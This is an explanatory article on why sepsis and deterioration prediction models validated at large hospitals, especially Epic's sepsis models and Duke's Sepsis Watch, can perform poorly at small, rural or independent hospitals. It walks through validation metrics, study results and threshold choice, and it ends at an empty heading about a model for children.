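# Why clinical AI validated elsewhere can fail at small, underrepresented hospitals

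## What counts as a validated clinical model, and which hospitals are left out?

A clinical risk model is a program that turns a patient's recorded data into a score for the chance of a particular outcome. Hospitals use such models mainly to monitor inpatients, and much of the research on how well the models work concerns sepsis and clinical deterioration.

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages the patient's own organs, and without quick treatment the patient may die. The early signs (fever, a fast pulse, rapid breathing, confusion) also accompany many milder illnesses, and no single test can confirm or rule out sepsis, so researchers use rules to count cases. A common one is Sepsis-3, a 2016 consensus definition. When applied to hospital records, it requires signs that doctors suspected an infection and evidence of failing organs. Clinical deterioration is a broader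 term for when a patient on an ordinary ward gets worse from any cause, such as sepsis, bleeding or a blood clot, and ends up in intensive care or dies.

### From a vital sign to the bedside

Suppose a 71-year-old woman is in hospital with a urinary infection. A nurse measures her pulse, breathing rate, temperature and blood pressure and enters them in the electronic health record, the software that holds the hospital's charts. A sepsis model in that software combines the new readings with her age, laboratory results and drugs, and her score rises from 3 to 7. Her score is now above 6, the alert threshold the hospital chose, so a notification appears on the nurse's screen. The nurse goes back to the room, finds the woman confused and calls the doctor, who orders blood tests and starts antibiotics and fluids.

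Only that last step can help her. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) explain that sepsis alerts are meant to prompt earlier antibiotics and fluids, while deterioration scores are meant to lead staff to call a rapid response team, monitor the patient more closely or escalate care. They also note that false alarms can lead to needless tests and antibiotics, avoidable transfers to intensive care, and alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alerts because most are false alarms. The process can fail at any step. For example, the woman's score is based on old data if nobody has taken her pulse since the evening, and the alert adds nothing if the doctor already started antibiotics at midnight.

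The model in this example probably came with the record software. Epic, the leading vendor, held 41.3% of the inpatient market in 2025. Its products include the Epic Sepsis Model and the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores the risk that a ward patient will need intensive care or die. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, then offers them to customers either ready-made or fitted to the customer's own data.

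### Measuring a model on 1,000 patients

The table sorts 1,000 invented patients by the score a sepsis model gave them. Forty of them later developed sepsis. The alert threshold lies just below the high band, so staff receive alerts only for the 120 patients in that band.

| Score band | Patients | Developed sepsis | Did not | Average predicted risk | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (alert) | 120 | 24 | 96 | 40% | 20% |
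| Middle | 200 | 10 | 190 | 10% | 5% |
| Low | 680 | 6 | 674 | 2% | 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 960 | 8% | 4% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 864 of 960, or 90%. Nurses mostly see the patients who set off an alert, so the more relevant measure for them is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. Here it is 24 of 120, or 20%. The inverse of PPV is the number needed to evaluate, which is five flagged patients for each true case. PPV also depends on how common the outcome is, so the same sensitivity and specificity give a lower PPV where sepsis is rarer.

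Moving the threshold trades one of these measures against another. If the hospital lowered it to include the middle band, the model would catch 34 of the 40 cases instead of 24, but staff would have to check 320 patients instead of 120, and PPV would fall to just under 11%. Patel and colleagues tabulate results for a real product, the Epic Deterioration Index, that show the same trade-off. A threshold of 41 gave a sensitivity of 50% and a PPV of 6%, or about 17 checks per true case, while a threshold of 54 gave a sensitivity of 24% and a PPV of 14%, or about 7 checks per true case. Which threshold is better depends on how many checks staff can make and how much harm a missed case would do.

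The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented data contain 40 × 960 = 38,400 such pairs. If a pair in the same band counts as half a success, the model ranks the equivalent of 31,600 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.82. Statisticians also call the AUROC the c-statistic, and they call the ability it measures "discrimination".

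Four in five of this model's alerts are false, despite its AUROC of 0.82, because the 960 patients without sepsis so outnumber those with it that even a small share of them can account for most alerts. Some researchers therefore report the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision (another name for PPV) across all thresholds. One common way to compute it weights the precision at each threshold by the share of cases that the threshold adds. Here that gives 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.106 + 0.15 × 0.04, or about 0.15. Chance level for AUPRC is the prevalence of the outcome, here 0.04, rather than the 0.5 used for AUROC, so 0.15 is nearly four times chance level. Because chance level depends on prevalence, AUPRCs from hospitals with different rates of sepsis are not directly comparable.

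Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. The invented model is poorly calibrated, since its predictions add up to about 82 cases of sepsis and only 40 occurred. Halving every predicted risk would correct this, but the AUROC would stay at 0.82 because the order of the patients would not change. A good AUROC is therefore no evidence of good calibration. Poor calibration matters when a hospital sets its alert threshold by predicted risk. With a threshold of 8%, the hospital would flag the whole middle band, whose real risk is 5%, and send 320 alerts where a well-calibrated model would send 120. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, criticized researchers for giving this property little attention although poor calibration can mislead clinical decisions and do harm.

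### Why no model is simply "validated"

All these measures depend on which patients the model is tested on. In internal validation, developers test a model on patients from the same population they used to build it, for instance by holding back a random part of the records. This catches overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its sample. External validation uses patients from places or periods not used to build the model. Local validation tests the model on patients of the hospital that will use it. A study at a Michigan teaching hospital can be a sound external validation of a vendor's model, but it is not a local validation for a 20-bed hospital in Montana.

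*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that one favourable external test, or even several, cannot make a model "externally valid", because patients and measurements vary and both change over time.

Patients differ between hospitals even when studies apply the same entry criteria. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at the other centres, and every model tested had a higher AUROC at the specialist centres. AUROC depends partly on how varied the patients are. When patients resemble one another, their predicted risks are close together and the model has less to separate them by. When another study tested 104 cardiovascular disease models on new data, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. After adjustment for differences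 in the patient samples it was 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from testing on more uniform patients and the rest had other causes.

Measurements differ because hospitals own different machines, order tests at different times and record information differently. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays that had an AUROC of 0.78 in an internal test. When the researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight and history, it fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital processes, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Much of the model's apparent performance had come from how that hospital handled its patients, and there is no reason to expect such patterns to hold elsewhere. Measuring more carefully at the new site does not fix this and may even make performance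 worse, because the model was trained on less careful measurements.

A validated model can also become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, already overestimated risk in Britain and Ireland in 2001, when it predicted an average mortality of 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUROC did not decline steadily over those years. A useful model can also make its own predictions look wrong, because an alert may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event.

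The spread of results between sites best shows how much this matters to one hospital, because a hospital about to start using a model learns little from its average performance. Researchers tested a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was a respectable 0.77, but a new site's AUROC would be expected to fall anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied far more, and actual deaths at a new site could be anywhere from 23% to 189% of the number predicted.

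One objection is that no model can ever meet this standard. Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge that good, consistent results from tens of varied, recent sites would be important and reassuring, but would not guarantee success at the next site. Strictly, the same is true of any generalisation from experience, and a hospital cannot make decisions by that standard. Their practical advice is more useful. Researchers should report how performance varies between sites instead of a single pass mark such as an AUROC above 0.7, and hospitals should validate a model locally before use and consider monitoring it afterwards. Their examples come mostly from outside sepsis care, but the pattern carries over. When Patel and colleagues pooled external tests of five Epic models, at least 93% of the variation in AUROC between sites was beyond what chance would explain for each model.

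Following this advice takes many patient records, however. Van Calster and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. At the invented hospital's sepsis rate of 4%, that means records from 2,500 to 5,000 patients. A large hospital sees that many in weeks or months.

### Small hospitals and underrepresented ones

The strictest American category of small hospital is the critical access hospital, which Congress created in 1997 after more than 400 rural hospitals had closed. According to Rural Health Information Hub's *Critical Access Hospitals (CAHs)*, such a hospital has at most 25 acute inpatient beds, is more than 35 miles from the next hospital (with exceptions, for instance in mountains), keeps acute patients for an average of 96 hours or less, and offers emergency care around the clock. In return, Medicare,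 the federal insurance programme for older people, pays it according to its costs. The Flex Monitoring Team's *Location of Critical Access Hospitals* (2026) lists 1,388 of them as of July 2026. With every bed full all year and an average stay of four days, a critical access hospital would admit about 2,300 patients a year and, at a sepsis rate of 4%, would see fewer than 100 cases.

Federal statisticians also use looser categories. They call a hospital small if it has fewer than 100 beds, rural if it is outside a metropolitan area, and independent if it belongs to no hospital system. These groups overlap considerably but are not the same. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals to estimate that 51% of US acute hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, 40% were rural, 30% had critical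 access status and 29% were independent. The typical US hospital is therefore small, at least when counting hospitals rather than patients.

Of these distinctions, independence may most affect what a hospital can do with a risk model. Mercy Hospital in Ada, Oklahoma, is rural but belongs to the Mercy system. Its chief medical officer says in OSU Agriculture's *Closing the AI divide* (2026) that data scientists and clinicians vet its AI tools before, during and after their introduction, and that an independent rural hospital might not have such resources.

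A hospital of any size is underrepresented when patients, records or working conditions like its own are scarce in the data developers use to build and test models. Many small rural hospitals fit this description. The National Rural Health Association (NRHA, 2025) describes rural health data as sparse, inconsistent and confined to separate institutions, and says rural patients are often older and have more complex illness. The association represents rural providers, but Applied Radiology's *AI's Rural Blind Spot*, a report on a review of 26 studies, also identifies the shortage of patient-level rural records as a barrier to building and testing models.

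A large city hospital can also be underrepresented. A safety-net hospital treats many people who have no insurance or who rely on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. Its patients may arrive later in an illness, and with less history in their records, than the patients whose data was used to train the model. With 600 beds, such a hospital may have more than enough sepsis cases to check through local validation whether the model works for them, but a critical access hospital often has too few. Conversely, a 60-bed hospital may be quite well represented if it shares its record system, its doctors and many of its patients with the teaching hospital where developers built the model.

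### Where the training data come from

The best-known count is now dated. In *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) summarised their survey of 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that trained diagnostic deep-learning algorithms on US patients. They could locate at least one group of patients in 56 of the studies. Of these, 22 used patients from California, 15 from Massachusetts and 14 from New York. They could trace no patients to 34 states. Stanford HAI, the university institute that published the summary, adds that 71% of the studies with a known location used patients from at least one of these three states, and about 60% used patients only from these states.

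Texas and Florida are the second and third most populous states, but Texas supplied patients to one study and Florida to none, so population does not explain this pattern. The more likely explanation is that researchers use the records of the academic centres where they work. The count has limits here because it mostly covers algorithms that read medical images, not scores for sepsis or deterioration. It also sorts patients by state, so a village hospital in northern California would count the same as Stanford's hospital.

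Later evidence points the same way, though it measures slightly different things. *MIMIC-IV*, a public collection of records from one Boston teaching hospital, is among the most widely used clinical datasets for training AI, according to *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of 390 clinical AI studies, found that 44% of the American studies gave no ethnic breakdown of their training data, so a hospital cannot compare the ethnic makeup of its own patients with that of the training data. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, a 2026 count of patients in 171 studies, found none from low-income countries and found that the American and Chinese samples came mostly from affluent areas. Those patients took part in studies of finished models, so the count does not show where the training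 data came from.

Patel and colleagues remark that Epic trains its models on a small number of hospitals, which is the most direct evidence about the risk scores that small hospitals actually run. Nobody has published a count of vendors' training sites by size or location, so we can only infer, though reasonably, that few of them are critical access hospitals.

### Who uses these models, and whose models they are

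In September 2025, ONC, the federal office for health information technology, published figures from a 2024 American Hospital Association survey. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive models inside their record systems, up from 66% a year before, but use varied widely by type of hospital. More than nine in ten of the hospitals using models used them to predict inpatients' course or risks, which includes sepsis and deterioration.

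| Type of hospital | Use predictive models | Users with the record vendor's models | Users with self-developed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical access | 50% | 90% | 44% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 77% | 52% |
| Independent | 37% | 82% | 23% |
| System member | 86% | 79% | 55% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 85% | 46% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 79% | 53% |
| Rural | 56% | 86% | 43% |
| Urban | 81% | 77% | 53% |

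Hospitals could name more than one source, so the shares add up to more than 100%. About half of the hospitals that received the survey answered it, and ONC weighted the replies to account for those that didn't. If the proportions hold, about 45% of all critical access hospitals, or roughly 600, run a model from their record vendor.

Among critical access hospitals that use models, 44% report self-developed ones, though few hospitals with 25 beds employ anyone who could build one. Much of this is probably due to system headquarters building models for their member hospitals. Among independent hospitals, the share is 23%. Richwine and colleagues also suspect that "self-developed" usually means a modified commercial product.

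The newest figures, from Richwine and colleagues' analysis of the 2025 survey, show that 69% of hospitals use predictive models and that 74% of those users get models from their record vendor. The 69% can't be read as a decline from the earlier 71%, because the later survey asked different questions and also counted models outside the record system. After Richwine and colleagues adjusted for other hospital characteristics, hospitals that belonged to a system were still 24 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use predictive models, and Epic customers were 21 points more likely than customers of other vendors. Critical access status made a difference of only 8 points, and rural location made almost none. Much of the apparent rural gap in the raw figures therefore seems to come from who owns the hospital and whose software it bought.

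Independent hospitals that use predictive models are the most exposed to the risk that a model validated elsewhere will fail on their patients. Four in five use models from their electronic health record vendor, and few have built their own. ONC found that they were much less likely than hospitals in health systems to have checked a model's accuracy on their own data.

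## What happened when sepsis alerts were tested at other hospitals?

Most of what an independent hospital can know about a sepsis model comes from tests at other hospitals. The most frequently tested is the Epic Sepsis Model. Version 1, released in 2018, is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each item in the record a fixed weight and adds up the results. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Both versions give each patient a score from 0 to 100 and update it every 15 to 20 minutes.

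In August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, according to Epic's own count reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

### Version 1 at a Michigan teaching hospital

Epic developed version 1 of its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

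In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published the best-known outside test. It covered 38,455 hospitalizations at the university's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. A hospitalization counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one failing organ within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalizations, about 7%, involved sepsis.

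The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8, it flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, a PPV of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Patel and colleagues list its specificity as 83%.

*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), gives two reasons why this result fell so far below Epic's. Epic counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, but billing habits differ between hospitals and even between departments. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they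 recognized it. He thought Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

The choice of which scores to count can change the result as much. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested version 1 on 77,582 hospitalizations at the same centre. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores recorded before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The higher figure has no practical value because it includes scores that rose too late to warn anyone. Epic's range and Michigan's 0.63 therefore measure somewhat different things, and neither Michigan study shows how much of the gap comes from the stricter measure and how much from different patients.

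Epic objected mainly to the threshold. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes a company statement that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning needed before real use. Epic said a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses because it would give fewer false alarms. That is a fair answer to the complaint about false alarms, but it does not address the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold could also only have added to the two-thirds of cases that the model missed.

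Epic also pointed to 183 patients with sepsis whom the model would probably have identified and whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These patients scored 6 or more and had not received timely antibiotics. They are the best evidence in the model's favour, because an alert might have changed their treatment. But the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in total, or about 38 for each of these patients.

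### Version 1 at nine hospitals and in two emergency departments

Poor performance was not limited to one teaching hospital. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023), a research letter, covered nine networked hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's figures by writing to the researchers. The AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72, so all nine hospitals fell below Epic's range. Chance can't explain much of the spread, because even the smallest hospital contributed about 34,000 encounters.

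The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's summary of the letter, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The link with sepsis rates comes mainly from the hospitals with the highest and lowest AUROCs. The two with the lowest, 0.54 and 0.56, had sepsis in about 12% of encounters, while the two with the highest, both 0.72, had rates of 4.0% and 4.8%. The other five show little pattern. One with a sepsis rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of only 0.60, while another with a rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70.

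The Michigan study and the letter tested the model's score. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the alert as staff received it in the emergency departments of two county hospitals in Houston. The alert popped up when a clinician opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6, so a patient could have a high score for some time before anyone saw the alert. The study covered all 145,885 adult encounters in 2023. The researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition, which they applied as a rise of at least two points on an organ failure scale in a patient for whom doctors had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. By that definition, 5,433 encounters (3.7%) involved sepsis. An alert appeared in 7,183 encounters.

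The abstract reports a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6% for sepsis within six hours of the alert, compared with 41.5% and 31.4% over the whole hospital stay. The figures differ because of how the researchers sorted the encounters.

| | Sepsis within six hours | Sepsis at any time in the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, counted as sepsis | 550 | 2,253 |
| Alert, counted as not sepsis | 6,633 | 4,930 |
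| No alert, counted as sepsis | 3,180 | 3,180 |
| No alert, counted as not sepsis | 135,522 | 135,522 |
| Sensitivity | 14.7% | 41.5% |
| PPV | 7.6% | 31.4% |

In 1,703 encounters (2,253 minus 550), the patient had both an alert and sepsis, but the sepsis did not begin within six hours after the alert. In the six-hour column, these encounters count as "not sepsis" and their alerts as false alarms, which lowers the PPV. They are also excluded from the total number of sepsis cases, which falls from 5,433 to 3,730. The 3,180 cases without an alert stay in the total, no matter when the sepsis began. The 14.7% is therefore 550 out of 3,730. Of all 5,433 cases, 10% had an alert in the six hours before onset.

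The whole-stay column instead overstates the model's performance, because it counts alerts that appeared after sepsis had begun. Ostermayer and colleagues found that about half of the 2,253 alerts were late in this way, and that the median lead time was zero minutes. They report that the other 1,126 alerts came in the six hours before sepsis, but their table lists 550, and they do not explain the difference. Even if the larger number is right, only 21% of patients with sepsis had an alert in those six hours.

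The researchers also simulated an alert that fired at random. It had a sensitivity of 1.3% and a PPV of 0.4%, so the Epic model clearly had some predictive value. Almost any alert that fires for one patient in twenty will have a high specificity when the condition is rare, so the random alert's similar specificity matters less than the researchers suggest. A more serious problem is that the real alert was live all year and may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis requires, which would make it look more accurate than it was.

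### The pooled estimate and Epic's reply

Patel and colleagues combined the external tests of version 1 and found an average AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The whole interval lies below Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. The average covers 922,754 hospitalizations, but they come from only three studies (the letter on the nine hospitals and the two Michigan studies). The first Michigan study's period falls entirely within the second's, so the average probably counts many hospitalizations twice. It excludes the Houston study, which gives no AUROC.

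The estimate is good evidence that Epic's figures did not hold elsewhere, but it effectively describes only one hospital network and one teaching hospital. Even the full range, from 0.54 to 0.72, includes no hospital outside those two organizations.

Epic replied in 2026 that the meta-analysis drew largely on its first-generation models. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson said that hospitals can fit the current sepsis model to their own patients, that independent researchers had validated it at four health systems, and that Epic advises customers to validate and customize its models. Epic is right about the model generation for sepsis, since all three studies tested version 1, but the findings still matter to organizations that run that version.

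### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic cites the validation study by Wong and colleagues, which covered 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. All four had used version 1 for their alerts. Each retrained version 2 on its own past patients and then switched to it, while version 1 kept calculating scores in the background. The researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition at every site and ignored scores from after the onset of sepsis. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of cases.

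| Health system | Hospitals in the study | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | One teaching hospital | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | One teaching hospital | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | Six academic and community hospitals | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
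| MetroHealth, Cleveland | One safety-net hospital | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

On the same patients, version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. This time, Epic's own AUROCs for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, were also close to what outside researchers found. The hospital still mattered about as much as the version. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.84 at its best site, higher than version 2's 0.82 at Michigan.

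Michigan is also the only place where the two published tests can be compared, though only roughly, because their definitions of sepsis differ. In the 2021 study, the model caught a third of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. Version 2 would catch 60% of cases, but staff would still have to check about eight flagged patients for each one.

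MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four but a lower PPV than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

These results have limits that matter to a small hospital. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how the model performs without retraining, because every site had retrained it. They also had to leave out 10% to 30% of each site's sepsis cases because these patients met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, which the model depends on early in a stay. As in Houston, the alerts were live and could have influenced who received cultures and antibiotics. This probably did not distort the results much here, because sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch and staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1.

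### Copying another hospital's threshold

The thresholds in the table run from 14 to 37. Retraining changed the model's parameters at each site, so the four health systems ended up with four different formulas, and a score of 30 from one need not mean the same as a score of 30 from another. The score is not a probability either, so it doesn't directly show a patient's risk. Differences between the patients may also add to the spread, but the study does not separate their effect from that of retraining.

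If a hospital needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases but copies Emory's 37, it will miss more than 40% of them. Staff will see few alerts and may conclude that the model is working well. If a hospital needs 37 but copies Michigan's 14, it will catch more than 60% of its cases but send many more false alarms, and the nurses will complain within days. Copying a threshold that is too high is more dangerous because nothing on the ward reveals the mistake. A hospital can discover it only by searching its records for cases that had no alert.

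Hospitals that don't retrain the model share the same formula, but that doesn't make it safe to copy another hospital's threshold. Version 1 had the same fixed weights everywhere. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of hospitalizations in the first Michigan study, while alerts appeared in 5% of emergency encounters in Houston. Patel and colleagues note that its PPV at this threshold differed even between the two Michigan studies, at 12% and 8%, although the AUROCs were almost identical. Part of the reason is that the sepsis rate was 6.6% in one study and 4.9% in the other.

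Epic suggests a score threshold of 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2. At that threshold, the retrained model would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems. A hospital should therefore decide what share of cases it wants to catch, or how many alerts its staff can handle, and then find the threshold that achieves this on its own patients.

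### One model with an AUROC of 0.86 and of 0.62

Many small hospitals may be unable to retrain version 2, because Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters, according to Patel and colleagues. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the model as supplied, without retraining, on 31,951 emergency and inpatient stays from late 2024 at one teaching hospital and two community hospitals in the Boston area. The model ran silently, so no alert could influence treatment. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays, as defined by a version of Sepsis-3 that uses a simpler scale of organ failure.

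The researchers first evaluated the model as most clinical studies do, with one result for each hospitalization. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score from the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, the sensitivity was 62% and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

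They then tested how well the same model predicted sepsis in the same patients. For each hour of a stay, starting two hours after admission, they took the model's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average hourly AUROC, weighted by the number of patients in each hour, was 0.62. The PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

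A hypothetical patient helps show how both can be true. A man spends a week in hospital. On the first evening his score reaches 40 and sets off an alert, but he does not have sepsis. The score then stays low until the fifth morning, when it rises to 30, and four hours later he develops sepsis. The count by hospitalization includes him once, with a score of 30, as a success for the model. It omits the false alarm, which the count by prediction includes as an error.

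Length of stay also affects how easily the model can rank patients. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, while those with sepsis stayed for 6.8 days. Someone who comes in with a sprained ankle and leaves after a few hours has little time to get a high score, so the model easily ranks that person below a patient with sepsis. The count by prediction compares patients at the same hour of their stay. After the first few hours, most patients with minor problems have gone home, and it is harder for the model to pick out sepsis among those who remain, because they are all fairly ill.

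Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method is biased because it uses knowledge of when sepsis began to select scores, and gives the two groups of patients different lengths of time. They concede that the alternative's results depend on the choice of time windows and are harder to interpret. The count a hospital needs depends on how it will use the score. The count by hospitalization is a reasonable guide if a high score puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, but the count by prediction comes closer to what a nurse will experience if each high score interrupts them.

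Other hospitals may see an AUROC higher than 0.62 by this measure. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within the next 12 hours. The gap has at least two possible causes, because their models had been retrained locally and they pooled all the predictions at a site instead of averaging hour by hour. The two studies agree better on false alarms. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The figure was only 4 to 8 if an alert counted as correct whenever sepsis followed later in the stay. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, which tested another locally trained version, found that the definition of sepsis can also change the results.

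Many hospitals try to reduce the burden of alerts by muting further ones for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour pause cut the number of alerts substantially, although most of those left were still false. But when Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours, the AUROC by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think this is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which mutes the alert that would have come at the right time. Missing that later alert must do less harm if staff keep watching the patient after the first.

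In Boston, the model also performed worse on older patients, which matters for rural hospitals because their patients are often older. Among patients over 69, the AUROC by hospitalization was 0.75 instead of 0.86. The model flagged about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis, compared with fewer than one in ten of those aged 34 to 69. The overall figures are therefore unlikely to apply to a hospital with mostly elderly patients.

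### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Not every sepsis model has performed worse outside the hospital where it was built. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built Sepsis Watch, a neural network, on its own records from 2014 and 2015, and has used it since 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Two of the departments are part of acute care hospitals and two are freestanding. A preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives results for each department, including results at a threshold of 0.8 on the model's 0-to-1 scale.

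| Emergency department | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC | AUPRC | Sensitivity at 0.8 | PPV at 0.8 | Alerts per day at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City (hospital) | 121,131 | 3.8% | 0.919 | 0.252 | 73% | 21% | 25 |
| Barberton (hospital) | 48,244 | 3.7% | 0.906 | 0.248 | 71% | 20% | 10 |
| Green (standalone) | 22,893 | 1.0% | 0.960 | 0.177 | 78% | 14% | 3 |
| Wadsworth (standalone) | 12,737 | 1.9% | 0.928 | 0.216 | 74% | 18% | 2 |

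At Duke the AUROC had been between 0.83 and 0.94, depending on the test, so it fell little or not at all when the model was moved. The AUPRC was lowest at Green, but so was the level expected by chance. The AUPRC was about 17 times chance at Green, compared with about 7 times at the two hospitals.

In the table, a single threshold gave nearly the same sensitivity in all four Summa departments, including one that saw only about 17 adults a day. With Epic's version 2, thresholds had to range from 14 to 37 to give similar sensitivity across four health systems. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the Summa departments all ran one unchanged model within one health system, while each system in the Epic study had retrained its own. Still, they suggest that a small site may be able to share a threshold with larger sites in its own system if they all run the same model, though it would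 still need to check.

The definition of sepsis is one likely reason this transfer succeeded when version 1 of the Epic model failed. A model will nearly always look better when it is tested on exactly what it learned to predict. Valan and colleagues judged the transferred model by a definition that the Duke team had developed earlier, which requires two signs of inflammation, an order for a blood culture and evidence of organ damage. Researchers judged version 1 by definitions that differed from the one Epic had used to build it.

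The setting probably helped at least as much. Valan and colleagues studied only patients who came through an emergency department, and only their first 36 hours. Most of these patients went home within hours, so the model had a very mixed group to rank. Epic's version 2 also did best in similar conditions. At Emory and MetroHealth, where the median stay was about five hours and most sepsis began in the emergency department, its AUROCs were 0.90 and 0.92, close to those of Sepsis Watch at Summa. Nobody has run the two models on the same patients, and it is hard to say from these figures that Sepsis Watch is more portable.

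The researchers stress that Duke trained the model on a diverse population, 30% of it Black, and that the model did about equally well for Black and white patients at Summa. That diversity may well have helped, but the study can't show that it did because it didn't compare the model with one trained on a less diverse population.

The result also calls for caution because most of the research team worked at Duke, so the developers were largely testing their own model. They used past records, which gave them the chance to find and correct mismatched data before running the model. In a live system at a hospital without data staff, such errors may go uncorrected. Valan and colleagues recommend a silent trial before any hospital picks a threshold. At Akron City, a threshold of 0.1 would have caught nearly every case but produced 147 alerts a day, of which about one in 47 was correct.

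### A vendor's model for children

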